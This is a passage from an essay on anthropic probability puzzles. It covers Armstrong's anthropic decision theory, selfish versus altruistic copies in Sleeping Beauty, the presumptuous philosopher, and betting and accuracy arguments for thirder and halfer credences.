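| Tails, both exist | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 0 | 1 − x | 0 |
| Expected value | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | −x/2 | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 0 |

Anti-Beauty is the hater of the psychologically selfish agent, and she loses £x after heads whichever of the identical people exists. All three of Beluga's claims are true for this kind of selfishness. Beluga's "never" holds only if the selfish agent doesn't care about worlds where she doesn't exist.

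The hater who corresponds to the physically selfish agent is a rival who gains whenever Snow White loses, even in a world where the rival was never created. That gain cancels her own possible loss after heads, so she is indifferent at every price. In Armstrong's story she has no reason to feel this way, since the copies fight only after tails.

One could replace the rival with lackofcheese's jealous hater, who pays £0 and whose grievance is easier to understand. The altruist would then have to be the one who cares about others only if she exists, and who pays £4/5. Physical selfishness would again be a midpoint between altruism and hostility, and its price of £2/3 would lie between theirs. But few people would call someone an altruist if she didn't mind other people's losses in worlds where she doesn't exist.

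### Learning one's room or name

The £1/2 price faces another difficulty when a selfish person learns more about who she is. Wei Dai asked about Room 1, which is occupied however the coin falls, and warned that if a selfish Beauty bets at even odds both before and after she learns that she is in Room 1, somebody can take money from her with certainty.

For example, a bookmaker could first offer everyone a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. He then tells the occupant of Room 1 where she is, and offers her a second bet that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.50 on tails. She considers both bets fair. After heads, the only person loses 50 cents. After tails, the occupant of Room 1 gains 50 cents and the occupant of Room 2 loses $1, a combined loss of 50 cents.

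After tails, the pair loses money overall, but a selfish person in Room 1 is happy with her 50 cents. She wouldn't have been happy beforehand, when she was equally likely to be the one who loses $1. Armstrong's remedy is to commit in advance, in this case to refusing the second bet even if she turns out to be in Room 1, where she will want to take it. A physically selfish person avoids the trap by declining the first bet, since she is twice as likely to exist and lose as to exist and win.

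Wei Dai followed up with a case that involves no copying. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them the result and tells the other one the opposite. If you hear "heads", the obvious top price for a ticket that wins $1 on heads is 99 cents. But if selfish people should bet like an average utilitarian who averages only over the people they might be, here those who heard "heads", the top price is 50 cents. Some people hear "heads" however the coin lands, so at a price of x dollars the average is a gain of 1 − x after heads and a loss of x after tails. Wei Dai added that in an infinite universe, where somebody makes every possible observation, such an agent would never learn anything from evidence.

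Armstrong got 99 cents by averaging over all 100 people. He thought that averaging only over those who heard "heads" would require adjusting for how much likelier people are to hear it after heads. The later definitions of selfishness avoid this problem because the 100 are different people who all exist whichever way the coin lands. Each can value her own money in both worlds and has a 99% chance of hearing the truth in either, so she will pay up to 99 cents whether she is physically or psychologically selfish.

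Lackofcheese raised a similar objection to having a selfish person average over everyone he might be in each world. Before he knows his name, this person will pay up to £1/2. If he learns that he is Jack, he rules out the world in which only Roger exists. Tails is then twice as likely as heads, so he will pay up to £2/3. He will also pay up to £2/3 if he learns that he is Roger. He therefore refuses to buy at 55p before learning his name, even though he knows that he is either Jack or Roger and would want to buy if he learned which.

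Armstrong first answered that linked decisions remove the paradox. When lackofcheese spelled out the preference, Armstrong replied that it was incoherent, because it averages over copies as a halfer would but ignores worlds without the agent as a thirder would. But Armstrong's own £1/2 agent counts those worlds. Suppose Jack has learned his name and can buy at 55p. If he counts only the worlds that contain him, he has a 1/2 chance of gaining 45p and a 1/4 chance of losing 55p, so buying is worth 8.75p. If he is psychologically selfish, he also counts the 1/4 chance that only Roger exists and loses 55p. This lowers the value of buying by 13.75p, to −5p, so he refuses, just as he did before he knew his name.

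This works only if Roger, on hearing "Roger", would do whatever Jack does on hearing "Jack". If Jack considers only his own purchase, he will pay up to £2/3 once he knows his name, and the objection returns. Even if their choices are linked this way, Jack has to turn down, for Roger's sake, a bet that favours him, although he now knows that Roger could have existed alone only if Jack had not existed.

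## The presumptuous philosopher, and whether bets reveal beliefs

Armstrong wanted a price for selfish copies partly because of another thought experiment, the presumptuous philosopher, which his 2011 post names in its title alongside Anti-Beauty. Nick Bostrom introduced it in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) as an objection to SIA. In his story, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. The first implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physics favours neither, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will rule one out. A philosopher tells them not to bother. Under SIA, a theory with a trillion times as many observers is a trillion times more likely, so he is already sure that the second is true.

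If physicists ran an experiment that favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still think the larger one a million times likelier. Most people find this absurd, but he is reasoning as a thirder does. If Beauty woke a trillion times after tails instead of twice, a thirder would be as sure that the coin had landed tails as the philosopher was of the larger universe before the experiment.

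Armstrong uses a version with a bigger gap, in which the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers. He points out that having more observers doesn't by itself make the larger universe more likely under SIA. If each universe contained exactly one such philosopher, SIA would leave him at even odds, because he is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger universe, but an observer there is a trillion trillion times less likely to be him. Armstrong therefore supposes that the small universe has one such philosopher and the large universe has a trillion trillion, all identical.

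Anthropic decision theory then treats the case as a Sleeping Beauty problem with a great many copies. An altruist who adds up everyone's gains will bet on the large universe at a trillion trillion to one, staking a trillion trillion pounds to win one. If the universe is small, one philosopher loses the whole stake, and if it is large, a trillion trillion philosophers win a pound each, so the totals balance. Armstrong thinks any remaining strangeness comes from expected utility theory, which always lets large enough stakes dominate a decision. A selfish philosopher also knows that his copies will bet as he does, but he doesn't care about their winnings. He gains one pound if he is right and loses one if he is wrong, so he bets at 1:1.

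Armstrong suggests this is why people react differently to the two stories. They tend to assume that Beauty cares about her other wakings, because she will eventually spend their winnings, and that the philosopher cares only about himself. This explains why the same person might accept Beauty's 2:1 odds but balk at the philosopher's, but not why the philosopher seems presumptuous when he tells the physicists to cancel the experiment, before anyone has offered him a bet.

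### A trillion trillion copies

Armstrong gives only the altruist's odds and the selfish philosopher's, but the two-copy formula extends to the cases in between. Let the large universe contain *N* copies and the small one a single copy, and let the coupon pay £1 if the universe is large. As before, *a* is the value an agent puts on a pound gained by another copy. If all the copies buy at £x, each expects

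1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · [1 + a(N − 1)](1 − x),

because after a win he counts his own gain in full and each of the other *N* − 1 gains at the rate *a*. The top price is therefore

x = [1 + a(N − 1)] / [2 + a(N − 1)],

as long as 1 + a(N − 1) isn't negative. The odds are 1 + a(N − 1) to 1. *N* here is the number of copies whose choices are linked to his, however many other observers there are. Armstrong makes a similar point about a universe in which some philosophers are altruists and others are selfish. The two groups want different things and will choose differently, so an altruist can't count the selfish philosophers' bets as following from his own.

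When *N* is a trillion trillion (10²⁴), the odds are extremely sensitive to *a*. A philosopher who values each copy's pound at 10⁻²⁴ of his own bets at about 2:1. If he values it at a billionth of his own, he bets at about a thousand trillion to one. If he dislikes the copies even slightly, with *a* at −10⁻²⁴, the most he will pay for the bet falls to almost nothing. The selfish philosopher's 1:1 is correct only if his indifference is exact to 24 decimal places, and few people are that indifferent to anyone. One can avoid this result by denying that concern for others adds up without limit. An average utilitarian, for example, bets at 1:1 however many copies there are.

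Anti-Beauty fares worse, because her losses and gains cancelled only when she had exactly one rival. With three copies in the large universe, she gains £(1 − x) there and counts her two rivals' gains as a loss of twice that. Her expected value is −x/2 − (1 − x)/2, a loss of 50p at every price. With four copies, she will buy only if the coupon costs more than £2, because in the large universe everyone overpays and she enjoys her three rivals' losses more than she minds her own. With a trillion trillion copies, she will pay any price noticeably above £1 for a coupon that can never return more than £1.

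Selfishness is still the even mixture of this hater and the altruist, because the hater counts the other copies' gains as losses and the altruist counts them as gains, so they cancel. But the hater's top price is no longer £0. For it to be £0, she would have to count each rival's pound as a loss of only £1/(N − 1). An even mixture of the altruist and this milder hater bets at N/2 to 1 rather than 1:1. So with more than two copies, Armstrong can't have both a hater who pays nothing and a selfish agent midway between her and the altruist.

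### Which selfish philosopher?

The 1:1 odds also depend on the kind of selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher values one particular individual. If the universe is large, that individual certainly exists. If it is small, only one of the *N* possible philosophers exists, and the chance that it is him is 1/N. Buying the coupon is worth

1/2 · (1/N) · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x)

to him, so he bets at N:1, exactly as the altruist does. He doesn't care about his copies at all, and he is still willing to stake a trillion trillion pounds to win one.

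A reader asked Armstrong about this difficulty. The paper's 1:1 odds seem to depend on the philosopher existing in both universes, but most of the philosophers in the large universe have no counterpart in the small one. The coupon is worth 50p only if some version of him buys a losing coupon when the universe is small. The reader imagined a button that no philosopher could press confident of surviving. It does nothing in the small universe, but in the large one it kills everybody who wouldn't have existed if the universe had been small.

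Under the paper's own definitions, a psychologically selfish philosopher counts the loss of whichever identical person exists in the small universe as his own, so there is always someone to buy the losing coupon. That gives odds of 1:1, but it makes the diagnosis less appealing. Readers probably picture a selfish philosopher as a particular man looking after himself, and it isn't obvious that he would regard a duplicate who existed in his place as himself. If he wouldn't, he has no selfish reason to be modest.

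The psychologically selfish philosopher is not modest about every bet either. In another of his 2011 posts, Armstrong considered the case where only one copy in the large universe gets the offer. An altruist then bets at 1:1, since there is one win or loss to count in either universe. The selfish philosopher, choosing a policy in advance, has only a 1/N chance of being the copy who wins in the large universe, but he counts the loss in the small one in full. The most he will pay is £1/(N + 1), so he will bet at N:1 that the universe is small. A halfer can come to favour the small universe just as strongly. Suppose that one particular room is occupied in either universe. If he learns that he is in that room and updates in the ordinary way, he becomes almost certain that the universe is small, just as Beauty's credence in heads rose to 2/3 when she learned that it was Monday.

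### What the physicists wanted to know

The physicists wanted to know how big the universe is, not what the philosopher would pay for a coupon, and the universe's size doesn't depend on whether he is an altruist or an egoist. Two philosophers with the same evidence but different feelings about their copies can reasonably make different bets, but it would be strange if that evidence supported a different cosmology for each of them. Someone who holds this view can accept every price Armstrong calculates and still think the prices don't answer the physicists' question.

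A commenter on the Anti-Beauty post came close to saying so. He asked why one should model indifference as an average of altruism and hate instead of using the probabilities. Armstrong replied that people disagreed about the probabilities, and that he was trying to extend his strong arguments about altruists to a more contentious case. The commenter thought this too arbitrary to succeed, since Anti-Beauty was "constructed solely to cancel out SB". He added that if you promise the philosopher a dollar for guessing the right universe, the problem has the same structure as Beauty's. Armstrong answered that the philosopher differs from Beauty because he doesn't care about his copies. The commenter saw that as the problem, because one can work back from choices to probabilities only if the probabilities affect what the agent wants. An agent designed to ignore other people's dollars won't reveal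 how likely he thinks it is that many other people exist.

The first complaint is right as far as it goes, because the mixture is an identity that holds for both thirders and halfers and so doesn't distinguish between them. The second goes a little too far, because the selfish philosopher does care about his own dollar, and whether he wins it depends on which universe he is in. But under ADT his price reflects only the 50% that the physicists had already given each theory, so we can't infer from it what he should conclude from his own existence.

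Armstrong gives a good example of a preference that looks like a belief. The Doomsday argument, which follows from SSA, says that humanity is likely to die out sooner than ordinary evidence suggests, because our living so early would then be less unusual. Armstrong offers an average utilitarian a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if an event occurs that ensures humanity's survival, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability occurs. Suppose each event has probability 1/2, and 200 billion people will ever live if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. A pound raises the average half as much in the larger population. The survival coupon pays only in the larger population, while the other coupon can pay in either, so the other is worth 1.5 times as much to her. She chooses it and seems to fear extinction, although she thinks the two events are equally likely.

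Armstrong takes this as a reason to stop worrying about the Doomsday argument. It is an equally good reason not to infer beliefs from bets, which leaves the question about belief open. Joe Carlsmith (2021) presses that question in defence of SIA. In *SIA > SSA, part 4*, he grants that one may want to follow policies chosen in advance, as ADT does, but asks that we not abandon epistemology. People who are selfish, or who reason causally, can still wonder whether they live in a vast universe or whether humanity is about to end. It doesn't help them to hear that the question disappears for someone with different values and a different decision theory.

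Carlsmith defends the philosopher by arguing that the alternatives are worse. He calls the case a candidate for a "good bullet", a counterintuitive conclusion that one might accept because it comes with a simple theory and because avoiding it leads to stranger claims. The conclusion also follows from an argument that many people find compelling in the ordinary case. If Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, she should give each combination of day and coin result a probability of 1/4. If she then learns that it isn't both heads and Tuesday, three equally likely possibilities remain, and heads has a probability of 1/3. With a trillion days, the same steps make her almost certain of tails, and Carlsmith sees no point between two and a trillion at which one could reasonably stop.

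Carlsmith's Oxford thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), argues that SIA is the better view and that accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion is worth considering, though he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. SIA also implies that the universe is certainly infinite if there is any chance that it is, and then gives no way to compare one infinite universe with another. This seems the more serious problem, because SIA stops giving usable answers, whereas in Bostrom's story it gives a definite answer that people dislike. Armstrong notes that ADT still works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options, which is an advantage if one only needs to decide what to do.

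### Payouts and accuracy

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) gives a reason for caution about using the results of bets to decide which credence is correct. In its example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of her other choices. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. A causal decision theorist who assumes that her other two choices match each other gains $100 by pressing Right, whether those choices are both Left or both Right. She therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, although she would have received $200 by pressing Left every time.

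Conitzer then adds a biased coin. She plays this game with 99% probability, and otherwise plays one that pays $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so her credence that she is in this game should clearly be 99%, and she presses Right. If she had the odds backwards, she would press Left and earn about $201 on average instead of $99, but the extra money wouldn't make her belief correct.

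The problem goes away if each waking adds its own amount to the total, regardless of what happens at the others. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always maximises her expected total in such games, and that a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. He doesn't think this settles the dispute, since a halfer can deny that she should care, once awake, about a total calculated beforehand. Armstrong would add that maximising a total is an altruist's goal. He raises the same objection to the Dutch books against halfers, which work only if the copies value one another's money in a particular way.

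It also applies to a more recent betting argument. In *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Abramowitz (2025) lets Beauty stake a fraction of her wealth at even odds each time she wakes, and assumes that she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions. If she stakes a fraction *b* on tails, one heads and one tails together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², which is greatest when *b* is 1/3. Someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3 would stake the same fraction under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets. Abramowitz concludes that Beauty is a thirder, and shows that a halfer following the same rule is open to a Dutch book.

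But Beauty wins twice after tails only because both wakings draw on the same purse. Suppose the two copies in the incubator have separate purses, and each cares about the growth of her own. A psychologically selfish copy then has one purse to consider after either result, so by the same reasoning she should stake nothing. A physically selfish copy should still stake a third, because she is twice as likely to exist after tails. The Kelly stake depends on both credence and preference, so one can't recover the credence from it without knowing the preference. Dutch books have also been used against thirders. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends the halfer answer and argues that causal decision theory is wrong for this problem, which leaves thirders open to a Dutch book. That fits Briggs's result that a thirder is vulnerable if she reasons evidentially.

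Accuracy looks more promising, since it involves no money and no copies to care about. The idea is to score a credence by how close it comes to the truth and choose the one with the best expected score. Suppose Beauty's credence in heads is *h*, and her penalty is (1 − h)² after heads and h² after tails. After tails she holds the same credence twice. If the two penalties count separately, she should minimise

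1/2 · (1 − h)² + 1/2 · 2h²,

which gives *h* = 1/3. If she averages them, the 2 disappears and *h* is 1/2. With *N* wakings after tails, adding gives 1/(N + 1) and averaging still gives 1/2, so the presumptuous philosopher is the one who adds. The choice that separated the total from the average utilitarian has come back as a choice about how to score beliefs.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) averages and concludes that Beauty should wake with a credence of 1/2. He still agrees with thirders that her evidence on Monday supports 1/3. He thinks the threat of amnesia keeps her from updating as an ideal reasoner would, and that the best rule then available to her conflicts with matching her beliefs to her present evidence.

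A reply, *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026), shows that this averaging is very sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. The averaging gives 1/2 if the researchers erase Monday's memories only after tails, 1/3 if they erase them either way, and 3/7 if they erase every waking. These versions differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. In a more extreme case, she wakes on a million days after tails, but on all except the first two somebody tells her the date at once. The average then gives those two days so little weight that she should be 99.9998% sure of heads when she doesn't know the date.

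Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all of these cases. The repaired rule is also flawed, because its answer changes if she has lucid dreams before she wakes. He also doubts that she should average at all. From Sunday's point of view, she could be right or wrong at each later waking, and it is hard to see why her accuracy at either one should count for less because there are two. That is a reason to add her accuracy across wakings instead of averaging it, though a halfer who cares about being right in as many experiments as possible needn't accept it.

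In 2017 Armstrong called probability the wrong tool for these problems, but he has since partly accepted it again. By 2021 he wrote that the rival assumptions give different probabilities because they answer different questions, and that SIA is basically ordinary Bayesian updating on one's own existence. SIA suits someone who wants most of her copies to be correct, while SSA suits someone who wants her copies to be correct in most universes. One reader rejected the choice, writing, "I just want myself to be correct." The presumptuous philosopher could say the same, but he would still have to decide whether a duplicate who is wrong in a universe without him counts as himself.
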